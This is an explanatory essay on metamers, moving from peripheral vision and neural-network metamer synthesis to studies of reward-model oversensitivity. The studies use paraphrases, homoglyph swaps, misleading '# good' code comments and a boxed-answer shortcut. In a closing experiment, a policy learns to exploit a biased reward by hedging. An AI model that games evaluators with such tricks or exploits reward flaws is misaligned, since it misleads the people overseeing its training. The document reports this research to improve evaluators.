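People see less detail away from the centre of their gaze. One explanation is that the visual system averages what it receives over patches that grow with distance from the centre. In 2011, Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli built a model of this that records texture statistics within each patch, and used it to generate images with the same statistics as a photograph. The model's scale factor is the width of a patch divided by its distance from the centre of gaze, so at a scale of 0.5, a patch 10 degrees out is 5 degrees wide. Observers could not tell two generated images apart at scales up to about 0.5, roughly the scale of the patches that neurons respond to in V2, an early visual area of the brain. Other researchers took this as evidence that the model discards the same information as human peripheral vision.

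In *Image content is more important than Bouma’s Law for scene metamers*, Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) object that these observers compared generated images only with each other, never with the photograph. Two samples of white noise with the same average brightness and contrast as a scene are hard to tell apart, but both are easy to tell from the scene. Wallis and colleagues therefore showed participants three images in a row, two of them identical, and asked which one was different. At a scale of 0.5, every participant distinguished photographs from generated images well above chance. The largest scale at which participants missed the difference was about 0.36 for images dominated by textures such as grass or gravel, and 0.22 for scenes with faces, buildings or text. At 0.22, a patch covers about a fifth of the area it covers at 0.5.

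The limit may be even lower than 0.22. For two of the scenes, participants easily spotted the generated version at 0.25, the smallest scale the experimenters could produce. A model of what human vision discards has to work for every image, so the limit has to be low enough for the hardest one.

Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, found the same gap with simpler statistics. One of their models averages brightness and the strength of patterns at several orientations and sizes. Participants could tell two of the model's images apart only above a scale of about 0.25, but could tell one of them from the original photograph above about 0.06. Unlike Wallis and colleagues, they found that the limit hardly varied between photographs, although some photographs made the task much easier above the limit than others did. For a picture of a llama with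 large cloud-like areas, participants never got more than 60% right, when guessing would give 50%.

Raters who compare two responses from the same policy are in a similar position to Freeman and Simoncelli's observers. If both responses lack the same thing, raters may not notice that it is missing, even though either response would look deficient beside a good answer from another source.

### How to make a metamer for a network

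Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, brought the method to neural networks for vision and hearing. People could not recognise the metamers from the networks' deeper stages. The 2023 study by Feather and colleagues covered many more networks and tried to find out what causes the mismatch. It made each metamer in four steps:

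1. Give the network a natural image or sound and record its activations A, which are all the values at one chosen stage.
2. Start a new input as white noise and record its activations A′ at the same stage.
3. Calculate the mismatch, ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, which is the size of the difference relative to the size of the original activations. Work out how each pixel or sound sample affects the mismatch, and adjust them all slightly to reduce it. The network itself does not change.
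4. Repeat 24,000 times, halving the largest permitted adjustment after every 3,000.

The researchers made each metamer with gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, but adjusted the input instead of the network's weights. The resulting activations come close to the original's but never match them exactly, so the researchers set a threshold by measuring how similar the activations were within each of a million random pairs of training images or sounds. They kept a metamer only if, on three measures, it matched its original better than those unrelated pairs matched each other, and only if the network gave it the same label as the original. When a metamer matches its original at one stage of the network, later stages match too, while earlier ones usually still differ.

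In the colour example with four wavelengths, each step of this procedure alters only the part of the light that the cones respond to. The result therefore keeps the starting light's metameric black, the part that does not affect the cones. Light A has energies (2, 4, 2, 3). Gradient descent towards A's three cone responses, starting from a light of (4, 2, 3, 1), ends at (3, 2, 4, 2), which is light B. Starting from an even light of (3, 3, 3, 3), it ends at (2.5, 3, 3, 2.5).

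The starting point matters in real experiments too. When Broderick and colleagues started from photographs instead of noise, traces of them, such as power lines, survived in the edges of the generated images. The scale at which two generated images became distinguishable fell from 0.25 to 0.11, while the limit for telling a generated image from the original barely changed. Only one participant, an author, compared the generated images with each other.

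A metamer that looks like noise therefore looks that way partly because it started as noise. The experiment shows that the procedure could match the network's activations without removing that noise. If the network had relied on the same features as people, the procedure would have had to add those features to the input.

### Recognition at successive stages

In the 2023 study's image task, participants saw a picture for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and clicked on one of 16 icons. In the word task, they heard a clip and typed the word in the middle of it.

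| | Image task | Word task |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 400 photographs, 25 per category | 400 two-second clips of speech |
| Possible answers | 16 categories, such as bear, boat and chair | 793 words |
| Accuracy from guessing | 6.25% | 0.13% |
| Accuracy on natural inputs in an earlier laboratory version | 89% | 86% |
| Participants included | 270, across 12 experiments | 120, across 6 experiments |

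Each experiment usually had about 20 online participants, and each participant was given only one version of any photograph or clip. The researchers excluded people who failed practice questions or missed more than one of 16 easy trials. Accuracy on natural inputs was about as good as in the laboratory, so inattention or poor equipment is unlikely to explain the results.

Feather and colleagues first tested ten image networks, five trained on the standard ImageNet collection and five on larger datasets. Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs, and participants recognised them. Participants' accuracy fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones, while the networks still classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs. Two speech networks produced the same pattern, and their late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

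Poor matching seems unlikely to explain this result, because the activations of metamers and originals usually had correlations close to 1, and the small variations in the match did not predict which metamers people recognised. The researchers also checked whether people consistently saw something else in the images, as they might in a picture of a dog that resembles a bear. They found no consistent confusions between categories at the late stages, which suggests that participants were guessing.

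The image task makes the mismatch look smaller than it is. People choose from only 16 options, so a rough outline may be enough to pick "bird", and they can score above chance (6.25%) even when the metamer is badly distorted.

### How training changes a network's metamers

Feather and colleagues tested whether training on labels makes a network's metamers unrecognisable to people, since a network trained this way might discard everything except the label. They used four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by being trained to represent two altered versions of a photograph, such as different crops, in a similar way. Some of these networks had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, but recognition still fell towards chance by the final stage. Labels are therefore not the cause, or at least not the only one.

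A second suspected cause was that image networks tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. Training on photographs repainted in different artistic styles reduces this tendency, but it made no detectable difference to whether people recognised the metamers.

Adversarial training helped much more. It makes small changes to training images that push the network towards wrong labels, then trains the network to label the changed images correctly. People recognised the metamers of every adversarially trained image network more often than those of the standard version. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect, so the benefit does not come from noisy training images in general. People still recognised most late-stage metamers less often than natural photographs.

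The speech networks allowed a finer comparison because their first stage is a fixed model of the inner ear that turns sound into a picture of its frequencies over time. Adversarial changes to the raw sound improved recognition in four out of five cases. Changes to the frequency picture worked better in both network designs. Which representation is attacked can therefore matter, and this may also apply to reward models trained in a similar way.

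The result can be reconciled with the finding by Tramèr and colleagues that training a classifier to ignore small changes made it worse at detecting small changes that mattered to people, because the two concern different inputs. Tramèr and colleagues searched close to a given image, while metamer synthesis starts from noise and can end far from the original. Adversarial training can stop a network from classifying some nonsense images far from the original as a dog, while also making it too insensitive to small changes in a real image of one.

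Constraining the images to be smoother during synthesis, a common technique for visualising what a network has learned, also made the metamers more recognisable. It takes less computation than adversarial training but helped less. It also hides the fault, because the constraint adds natural-looking structure that the network did not require.

### What predicts whether people recognise a metamer

Metamer tests would be unnecessary if a standard benchmark already measured the same thing. Feather and colleagues compared several benchmarks with how well people recognized each network's metamers. A correlation of 1 would mean that a benchmark ranked the networks in exactly the same order as human recognition did.

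| Candidate | Number of networks | Correlation with human recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to adversarial examples, mixed image networks | 26 | 0.73 |
| The same, only adversarially trained image networks | 25 | 0.31, not significant |
| Robustness to unusual images, on two benchmarks | 26 | −0.16 and −0.17, not significant |
| Prediction of responses across the auditory cortex | 17 | −0.06, not significant |

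The 0.73 comes mostly from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among those with it, the more robust networks did not clearly have more recognisable metamers. However, with only 25 networks, the measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. The results for unusual images, such as line drawings and silhouettes, are stronger evidence against a strong positive relationship.

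A comparison of two modified versions of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, supports the same conclusion about robustness. One version smooths the signal before discarding samples, which prevents fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. The other begins with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex. The two were equally robust to adversarial examples, but people recognised the smoothing version's metamers much more often. The improvement was concentrated at intermediate stages, with little at the last ones.

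Adversarial examples and unrecognisable metamers are opposite kinds of mismatch, so correcting one in a network does not necessarily correct the other.

The comparison with brain data is more surprising, because four of the first five image networks ranked between 1st and 11th at the time on Brain-Score, a benchmark that tests predictions of neural activity in the visual system. A network's score was not significantly correlated with the recognisability of its metamers in any of the four visual areas. In the speech area of the auditory cortex, the correlation was 0.58, but it was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The highest correlation possible given the measurement noise was about 0.78.

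These brain benchmarks mostly use natural images and sounds. Two networks can agree on those and differ on other inputs. Tests of reward models may have the same weakness, since developers usually use held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data. High accuracy on these comparisons does not establish that the model shares people's invariances on other inputs.

Other networks predicted human recognition much better. The researchers gave each network's metamers to all the others, and how often those networks assigned the right label closely tracked human recognition across 219 stages of image networks and 144 stages of speech networks. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since early-stage metamers resemble the originals and anyone can recognise them. But late-stage metamers from a standard network were usually unrecognisable to other networks as well as to people, even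 when the networks had learned the same task. Much of what a network ignores therefore appears to be specific to that network.

Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier for other networks to recognise. Adversarial training therefore probably removed some of the networks' peculiar invariances, since replacing them with other peculiar invariances should not have made the metamers easier to recognise.

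This suggests that a developer could screen an evaluator cheaply, before paying people to look at thousands of inputs, by looking for pairs of inputs that it treats as the same and other models treat as different. The screen would miss any invariance that the models share, which is a particular concern if they have the same base model or training data.

### Metamers for several networks at once

If each network has its own invariances, a metamer that matches several networks at once should reflect fewer of them. In the colour example, a light that looks the same as A to two people with different lenses has to satisfy both people's equations, which leaves fewer possible lights than either person's equations alone.

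Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this prediction by switching among three or four networks every few steps of the synthesis, then testing the resulting metamers on about 25 other networks. Groups of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, produced metamers that other networks still recognised at late stages. Groups of vision transformers, which compare all parts of an image with each other, did not. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often failed to recognise.

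The paper concludes that convolutional networks produce more "human-like" metamers, but its evidence does not fully support this. It measured recognisability by the accuracy of other networks and appearance with nine automatic image measures, and it reports no experiment with viewers. The latest stage it tested was also only 80% of the way through each network, whereas Feather and colleagues went all the way to the final stage, where recognition was worst. The natural-looking but unrecognised images show that an automatic measure of naturalness can conflict with a classifier's result for the same picture. Finding out which of the two is closer to human judgment would require testing people.

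The method also works on inputs that nobody perceives as a whole. A graph network processes items, each with a list of features, and the links between them, such as documents joined by citations. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept the links and generated new features that produced nearly the same activations. For one standard network on the Cora dataset, 96% of the items kept their labels even though the new features had a similarity of only 11% to the originals (100% means pointing in the same direction).

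The paper also gives a formula for the number of independent small changes to an input that barely affect a network's response. If the input has d features and the network's response to small changes has rank r, meaning that it can vary in r independent ways, the number is d − r. For the eye with three types of cone and four wavelengths, this is 4 − 3 = 1. Networks with wider internal layers can have a higher rank, and widening the layers from 16 to 64 values reduced the excess invariance by the paper's measure.

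When Xu and colleagues tried to alter the links instead, the procedure produced graphs almost identical to the originals, and even then only about 80% of items kept their labels. They suggest that metamers of this kind do not exist for the two networks they tested. The failed search is weak evidence for that, because gradient descent is poorly suited to changing links, which are either present or absent. The study had no human participants either, so it used similarity formulas to support describing the invariance as a departure from human intuition. People have no ordinary perception of a table with hundreds of features that could be compared with the networks' invariance.

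### Which mismatches run in both directions

Metamers for one network may also work for a second network, even when the second network's metamers fail for the first. Similarly, lights that match for an eye with three cone types also match for an eye that has lost one of those types, but the reverse is not always true.

In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) generated metamers for families of encoding models and tested each metamer on the other families. An encoding model predicts a person's brain activity from the image they are viewing. The researchers fitted each of 80 image networks from 15 families to brain scans of eight people, separately for two visual areas, which gave 1,280 encoding models. For each of 600 target images, they generated one metamer per family, 9,000 in total.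 Each metamer matched its target in the responses predicted by all the family's models.

The error scale runs from 0, when the metamer and the target produce the same predicted response, to 1, when the predicted responses differ as much as those to two unrelated photographs. The average error was 0.087 within the model family that generated the metamer and 0.413 across families, even though all the models had learned to predict the same brain data.

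Transfer between families was often asymmetric. Metamers made with the VGG family transferred relatively well to other families, but VGG models responded differently to metamers made with the others. The MobileNet family showed the opposite pattern. VGG models may retain more distinctions, as an eye with three types of cone does. The families also differed in size, from one to 15 models, and matching more models at once imposes more constraints. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that unequal constraints or unequal difficulty of synthesis may explain part of the asymmetry.

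Most of the variation came from each family's general tendencies, such as how well its metamers transferred to the others. Particular pairings also mattered, and accounting for them reduced the error in predicting transfer to new target images by 6.4%. If learned evaluators behave the same way, an evaluator that checks another's blind spots well may have blind spots that the other cannot check, so a developer would need to test each against the other.

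This study compares predicted brain responses, and no viewers took part in it. The median correlation between predicted and measured responses ranged from 0.24 to 0.48, depending on the person and the visual area. Two images for which an encoding model predicts matching responses could therefore produce quite different activity in the brain.

### From classifiers to evaluators

None of these networks is a reward model, and the method is harder to apply to one, partly because words, unlike pixels, can't change by tiny amounts. Xu and colleagues faced a similar problem with features that are either on or off. They adjusted a continuous score for each feature and switched on those with the highest scores at every step. The same approach could in principle choose words, but it would not by itself produce readable sentences.

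The choice of stage matters more for a reward model. Its last stage is a single number, so it is easy to find two unrelated responses with the same score. Such a match may not indicate a fault, because equally good answers should get equal scores. It is therefore more useful to ask people whether one response is better than the other than to ask what kind of thing each one is. A metamer test at an earlier stage could reveal information that the model has lost, but people would still have to decide whether that information should affect the score.

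Synthetic metamers are also very different from ordinary inputs. Feather and colleagues note that similar networks often judge natural images and sounds as people do. One unrecognisable metamer proves that a network merges things people distinguish, but near-chance recognition of metamers does not mean that the network is wrong about most photographs. The synthesis also does not sample evenly from all the matching inputs, so counting failures does not reliably estimate how many there are. The cases that matter for an evaluator are those that a policy can produce.

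Passing the test is weak evidence that a network matches human perception. A network that copies its input unchanged would pass, because its only metamer for any image is the image itself. As an evaluator, it could still be badly oversensitive, because it responds to every difference. A network can also pass with metamers that people easily tell apart from the originals, since people only have to recognise what the images show.

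Listeners can identify a word from any speaker while still hearing whose voice it is. Feather and colleagues suggest that the brain, unlike the tested networks, may store the word and the speaker separately instead of discarding one to recognise the other. To encourage this in networks, they propose training on several tasks at once or adding a goal of modelling the input itself. If they are right, training an evaluator only to produce one score does little to preserve distinctions that a different question would require.

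The largest limitation of this method is that it works in only one direction. Researchers can generate inputs that a network fails to distinguish and show them to people, but not the reverse. Gradient descent requires calculating how each change to the input affects the observer's internal values. Researchers can do this for a network, but they cannot measure the brain's responses in enough detail to do it for a person.

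For the same reason, nobody can check directly whether each person has invariances peculiar to them, as networks do. People do have them in colour vision, because their lenses and pigments differ. For recognition, Feather and colleagues argue from indirect evidence that a system does not have to have many, because changes to training and design reduced them in networks.

The experiments on peripheral vision offer a partial way around the problem. Researchers propose a model of what people discard, generate images from it, and ask people whether they can see the difference. In the experiments by Broderick and colleagues, participants could not distinguish generated images from photographs at small enough scales, even though the pixels differed greatly. Experimenters could give pairs like these to a learned evaluator and check whether its score changes. However, these pairs cover only the differences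 that someone thought to model, for viewers who kept their eyes on one point and saw each image for a fifth of a second. Raters who can look around an image or reread an answer will notice more, so experimenters have to test them under their working conditions or use their judgments to guide the search for metamers.

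## Tests of reward models on answers people treat as equal

Researchers test reward models for oversensitivity by taking answers that people should treat as equal and checking whether the model does too. This reverses metamer synthesis, in which researchers start with inputs that a network treats as the same and check whether people agree. Reward models often fail the oversensitivity tests, but mostly on differences that any reader can see, such as a synonym or a change in layout. Only the answers in a test with look-alike letters come close to being strict metamers for readers, and evaluators did badly on that test.

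### Rewording both responses

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) builds on RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. It alters these inputs in 28 ways and measures how often an evaluator still ranks the better response first.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 9 | Put ten quotation marks on each side of the text; add a random Twitter handle; write the prompt in a simple cipher and explain the cipher |
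| Naturalistic | 10 | Paraphrase; translate into Spanish and back; add typos; swap letters for look-alikes |
| Aimed at one subject | 9 | Rename the variables in code; swap the format of mathematical answers; wrap a harmful request in a jailbreak prompt |

Most of the tests make the same change to both responses, because an edit that preserves meaning can still affect quality. For example, a rater could fairly mark down an answer for style if it were wrapped in quotation marks. If both responses have them, the better one should still score higher.

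The ten evaluators were among the highest-ranked on RewardBench in December 2024. Seven are reward models, and three work like AI judges, reading both responses and choosing A or B. The table gives each evaluator's percentage accuracy before and after three of the changes. The starting figures differ between columns because each change applies to different prompts.

| Evaluator | Keyboard typos | Mathematical answer formats swapped | Misleading comments in code |
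|---|---|---|---|
| GRM 3B | 90 → 84 | 93 → 80 | 96 → 10 |
| GRM 8B | 90 → 82 | 91 → 86 | 96 → 32 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 91 → 87 | 95 → 73 | 93 → 22 |
| URM 8B | 85 → 84 | 98 → 91 | 86 → 15 |
| QRM 8B | 75 → 81 | 55 → 53 | 70 → 18 |
| InternLM2 20B | 88 → 82 | 94 → 95 | 96 → 56 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | 83 → 66 | 91 → 71 | 80 → 39 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B (judge) | 89 → 86 | 95 → 80 | 97 → 21 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B (judge) | 92 → 90 | 97 → 83 | 99 → 42 |
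| Self-taught evaluator 70B (judge) | 91 → 85 | 84 → 79 | 98 → 63 |

The misleading comments are one of the few changes applied differently to the two responses. Wu and colleagues added "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the faulty one. Comments don't affect what a program does, but eight of the ten evaluators then chose the faulty program more often than not. When both programs had "# bad" on every line, Skywork-Reward 8B and Skywork-Critic 70B were as accurate as before, so they were responding to the comments' content, not just their presence.

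Adding quotation marks or Twitter handles lowered most evaluators' accuracy by no more than a point or two. Paraphrasing lowered it more, from 91% to 75% for Skywork-Reward 8B and from 92% to 82% for Skywork-Critic 70B. The reward model with the highest accuracy on the original inputs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes, so the original benchmark is a poor guide to which reward model is most reliable.

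Editing both responses in the same way hides some faults. If an edit lowers both scores by 5 points, their order and the measured accuracy stay the same. Wu and colleagues found that some edits with little effect on accuracy still changed the scores a lot. *DynaCF* (2026) proposes a more direct measure, which edits only the response that raters chose. It removes surface properties such as formatting, wordiness or tone and compares the chosen response's score lead over the rejected one before and after. Because the rejected response's score stays the same, the change in the lead equals the difference in score between the two versions of the chosen response. If people think the two versions are equally good, this difference directly measures the reward model's oversensitivity.

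### Look-alike letters

Some Unicode characters, such as the Latin "e" and the Cyrillic "е", look the same on screen but have different codes. If one replaces the other, a reader sees the same word, but a language model reads text as numbered chunks called tokens, and the Cyrillic letter produces different ones. Of the 28 changes, this swap is the closest to a strict visual metamer.

It was also among the most damaging of the naturalistic changes. Skywork-Critic 70B fell from 92% to 59%, InternLM2 from 88% to 53%, and GRM 8B from 90% to 51%, about the level of random guessing. Typos on neighbouring keys, which anyone can see, lowered the three evaluators' scores by 2, 6 and 8 points, respectively. The comparison is rough because the two tests may alter different numbers of letters.

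A fall from 92% to 59% means that at least a third of the pairs changed order. The evaluator therefore responds to a change in the look-alike text that readers can't see, and it no longer reliably detects a difference in quality that is as obvious to them as before.

Wu and colleagues assert that people cannot tell these characters apart, but they did not test any readers. Some of the characters are only similar, and some fonts make the difference visible. The characters are metamers for someone looking at a screen, but a rater who searched the text for a word would notice that something was wrong. A developer can easily remove this fault by converting look-alikes to standard letters before scoring. The result is most useful as proof that ordinary evaluators can depend heavily on something a reader doesn't see. It provides little evidence of how often a policy would produce such text unprompted,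 although Wu and colleagues note that software for reading scanned documents can introduce it.

### A shortcut in the mathematics questions

In RewardBench's mathematics questions, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, using the typesetting command `\boxed{}`, while the incorrect solution always puts it under the heading "# Answer". An evaluator could get every question right by looking for the box.

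Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the reasoning. Skywork-Reward 8B's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%. Scores dropped for correct solutions and rose for incorrect ones, as expected if the format had been raising scores. The effect varied between evaluators, and InternLM2 showed none.

The box is a visible example of the theoretical problem of a feature that always accompanies quality. The test doesn't show where the evaluators learned to favour it. They may have learned this from training data with the same pattern, or from good mathematical writing, which tends to box its answers. The original benchmark could not have exposed the preference, because every correct answer in it was boxed and no incorrect answer was. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) cites this artefact as one reason why RewardBench is no longer suitable for comparing the best reward models.

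### Are the reworded answers still equal?

Wu and colleagues rely on the design of each change and a small number of manual checks as evidence that the altered responses are as good as the originals and that the better response is still better. They did not ask raters to confirm either point.

Renaming a variable can't alter what a program returns, but other changes plainly alter the meaning of a response. In one published example, "Dolphin and shark" becomes "Dolphin in Shark" after speech synthesis and speech recognition. Deleting a word at random can remove the one that made an answer correct. If such a change damages the better response more than the other, an evaluator may be right to change its ranking.

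For three of the changes, including these two, Wu and colleagues kept a new version only if its similarity to the original was at least 0.7 according to another network, the Universal Sentence Encoder. The standard of sameness used to test the reward models therefore depends partly on another model. The encoder has its own invariances, so it may give a high similarity score to two sentences that a reader would distinguish.

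The paraphrases have a similar weakness, because a language model wrote them. A drop of 10 to 16 points is probably too large for bad paraphrases to explain entirely, but they could explain part of it. The format swap and the code comments are better evidence, since anyone can check that the mathematics and the program's behaviour are unchanged.

### A penalty for scoring paraphrases differently

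Wu and colleagues also tried to repair the problem. They trained a reward model on responses that people had scored, together with an automatic paraphrase of each response. For a prompt x, a response y with human score s, and a paraphrase ỹ, training minimises

(RM(x, y) − s)² + α (RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ))².

The first term keeps the model's score close to the human score. The second penalises any gap between the model's scores for the response and its paraphrase, much as a tie label would. Without the first term, a model could minimise the second by giving everything the same score. Wu and colleagues usually set α to 10. If the human score is 3 and the model gives the response 3.2 and the paraphrase 2.6, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 10 × 0.36 = 3.6, so training mostly reduces the gap.

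The table compares this model with one trained only on the first term. It shows accuracy on the original inputs, then accuracy on the altered inputs averaged over the changes.

| Category | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

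The drop in accuracy shrank in every category, by roughly half for the two kinds of chat. Part of this was because the penalty lowered accuracy on the original inputs in every category. For safety, the penalised model was also less accurate on the altered inputs, which Wu and colleagues suggest is because the training data had no explicit safety examples. They regard accuracy on altered inputs as the better guide to quality, since shortcuts such as the boxed answer may inflate accuracy on the original inputs.

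Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples, each with the original's human score, helped less than the penalty. On the harder chat questions, it raised accuracy on altered inputs from 54.1% to 54.6%, while the penalty raised it to 57.7%. The penalty's benefit therefore comes mainly from directly comparing the scores of the original and its paraphrase.

Training on paraphrases also helped with changes that were unlike paraphrases. On the harder chat questions, the drop from other changes shrank from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the drop from paraphrasing barely moved, from 6.6 to 6.4. This would be surprising if the model was learning what a paraphrase is. The penalty may have made the scores less dependent on exact wording in general, but the experiment doesn't establish how it worked.

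To test the effect on outputs, Wu and colleagues generated 64 responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. They also fine-tuned a model on responses selected this way. Llama 3 70B, acting as judge, preferred the results from the penalised reward model to those from the standard one in up to 59% of comparisons. When only responses of nearly equal length were compared, the preference rates were 58% and 57% for selection and 52% for fine-tuning. With 100 to 250 comparisons each, 52% is indistinguishable from an even split. The same Llama model had written the paraphrases, so a human comparison would be more convincing.

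A similar penalty has since worked on reward models that score a recorded sequence of actions against a written instruction. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that rewording the instruction could reverse which reward was higher. Averaging scores over several rewordings only partly solved this and required extra runs of the model. Adding a training penalty for inconsistent scores improved both consistency and accuracy without requiring extra runs when scoring.

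All these penalties train the evaluator to give similar scores to whichever answers the developer treats as equivalent. If the paraphrasing model drops an important qualification, the evaluator learns to ignore that qualification. A penalty meant to reduce oversensitivity could then make the evaluator miss differences that matter.

### Why a perfect ranking can still be oversensitive

Accuracy on pairs with one better response cannot reveal how an evaluator treats equals. Viswanathan and colleagues write their two measures as formulas, where u is the true quality of a response, which they assume is a whole number, r is its score and ε is the tolerance:

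discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given u(a) > u(b))

specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given u(a) = u(b)).

Suppose wrong answers have a quality of 0 and right answers a quality of 1, and the reward model adds an error anywhere between −0.5 and +0.5. Right answers then score between 0.5 and 1.5 and wrong ones between −0.5 and 0.5, so every right answer ranks above every wrong one. But the scores of two right answers differ by a third of a point on average. The values in the table come from the paper's formulas, 1 − ε²/2 for discriminative ability and ε(2 − ε) for specificity.

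| Tolerance | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% |
| 0.33 | 94% | 56% |
| 0.67 | 78% | 89% |

The average of the two never exceeds 83% at any tolerance. Replacing each score with "above 0.5" or "below 0.5", which Viswanathan and colleagues call discretisation, raises both to 100%. This works here because the errors are too small for the two groups to overlap and the cutoff falls between them.

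The Wimbledon example is messier. In it, Skywork's reward model scored the doubles champion Robert Farah below Jack Sock, a wrong answer. The model also gave different scores to partners who won the same title together. Barbora Strýcová scored −1.7 and her partner Hsieh Su-wei −8.2, while Juan Sebastián Cabal scored −15.4 and his partner Farah −19.3. A difference between titles can't justify these gaps, since each pair shared one. ArmoRM, another reward model, scored both Cabal and Farah below Sock.

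In reinforcement learning, such gaps affect which answers the policy learns to give. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a policy produced Djokovic and these four doubles champions, their average Skywork score would be about −9.2. Training would then make Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh more likely and Cabal and Farah less likely, although all five answers are correct.

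Specificity depends on the assumption that quality comes in whole numbers. If quality were continuous, no two responses would be exactly equal, and specificity would have nothing to measure. Viswanathan and colleagues reply that people can perceive only a limited number of differences, but that limit doesn't necessarily sort answers into levels. A rater may be unable to choose between A and B, or between B and C, and still see that A is better than C. Any method that puts A and C in different groups must also separate A from B or B from C, which the rater can't do.

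### Questions with several right answers

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) included Ties, a set of 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", in *RewardBench 2*. They wrote the prompts by hand with help from AI models, and checked the answers by hand. To be accurate on this set, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one. A second measure, the margin, requires the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one to be larger than the spread of scores among the right answers. The overall score weights accuracy at 60% and the margin at 40%.

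In 2025, Skywork-Reward-V2 8B had the best average of any reward model across the whole benchmark and scored 81.2 on Ties. Several models with lower averages did better on Ties, including LMUnit, a judge that scored about 90. AI judges also differed considerably, with Claude Opus 4 scoring 83.7 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 67.2.

An evaluator can pass both parts of the test and still be oversensitive. Suppose two right answers score 10 and 2, and the best wrong answer scores −7. The evaluator gets full marks despite scoring the right answers 8 points apart, because the gap between the lower one and the best wrong answer is 9 points. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore applied their own measures to the same prompts, with a tolerance of 10% of the spread in scores for each prompt. They also tested a method for merging close scores. The table shows discriminative ability, then specificity.

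| Reward model | Original scores | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2%, 42.4% | 97.4%, 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1%, 45.2% | 96.0%, 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0%, 41.4% | 82.6%, 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3%, 35.4% | 85.4%, 56.0% |

All four reward models were good at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their original scores also separated more than half of the equal pairs. These figures depend on treating all right answers to a prompt as equally good and all wrong answers as equally bad. Treating right answers as equal is reasonable when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. Treating wrong answers as equal is harder to defend, because a near miss can be better than nonsense, and an evaluator that reasonably scores it higher loses specificity. No raters compared the answers within either group, and the figures also depend on the chosen tolerance.

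### How the merging works

A developer doesn't know where the boundaries between levels of quality lie. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them from how unstable the scores are, in a procedure they call reward clustering:

1. Run the reward model four times on each response, each time switching off a random 2% of its internal values. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout. The spread of the four scores serves as an estimate of the model's uncertainty.
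2. For each pair of responses to a prompt, calculate the probability that their scores are really within a distance Δ of each other, treating the uncertainty as a bell curve.
3. Group the responses so that this probability exceeds a threshold for every pair in a group.
4. Replace the scores with whole numbers, giving the lowest group the lowest number.

For the two Skywork models, Δ is 10 points and the threshold is 80%. If each score has a standard deviation of 3, two responses whose mean scores are 3 points apart have a 95% chance of scoring within 10 points of each other, so they can share a group. The chance drops to 68% when the means are 8 points apart, which is too low for them to share one.

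By the same calculation, Djokovic and Farah can't share a group however uncertain the scores are, because they are 18 points apart. Farah and Sock are half a point apart and would have a 98% chance of sharing one, so the right answer and the wrong one may well end up together. Reward clustering removes gaps only if they are small, regardless of whether they matter. This weakness helps to explain why specificity rose only to about 50% for the Skywork models.

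Averaging the four scores instead of grouping them barely changed Skywork V1's specificity, which went from 42.4% to 42.2%. Most of its unwanted gaps are therefore stable, so running the model more often won't remove them and a policy could learn to exploit them.

The results also depend on the measure used. Reward clustering raised the average of discriminative ability and specificity for all four models but lowered their overall Ties scores. Skywork V1's overall score fell from 80.2 to 69.8, mainly because a tie between a right and a wrong answer counts as a failure on that measure. Viswanathan and colleagues chose Δ and the threshold using 13 prompts they had written, so both settings reflect their judgment of which answers are equal.

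### What happens when a policy trains on the scores

Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether oversensitivity harms training by deliberately introducing it into the training data. They collected responses to prompts with checkable instructions and sorted them by whether they followed the instructions and whether they hedged with words like "possibly" and "maybe". In 80% of the training pairs, one response followed the instructions and the other did not. In the remaining 20%, the two were equally correct and the label favoured the one that hedged. A second dataset had a 90 to 10 split. They trained a reward model on each dataset, then used each reward model to train a policy.

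With the 80 to 20 split, the policy at first got better at the task, but as training continued it hedged more and followed the instructions less well. At step 64, it answered a riddle whose solution was a casino with "possibly a nightclub but likely a casino". By step 112, its answer was full of "possibly" and no longer gave a clear solution. With the 90 to 10 split, the policy also lost some accuracy, but not as much.

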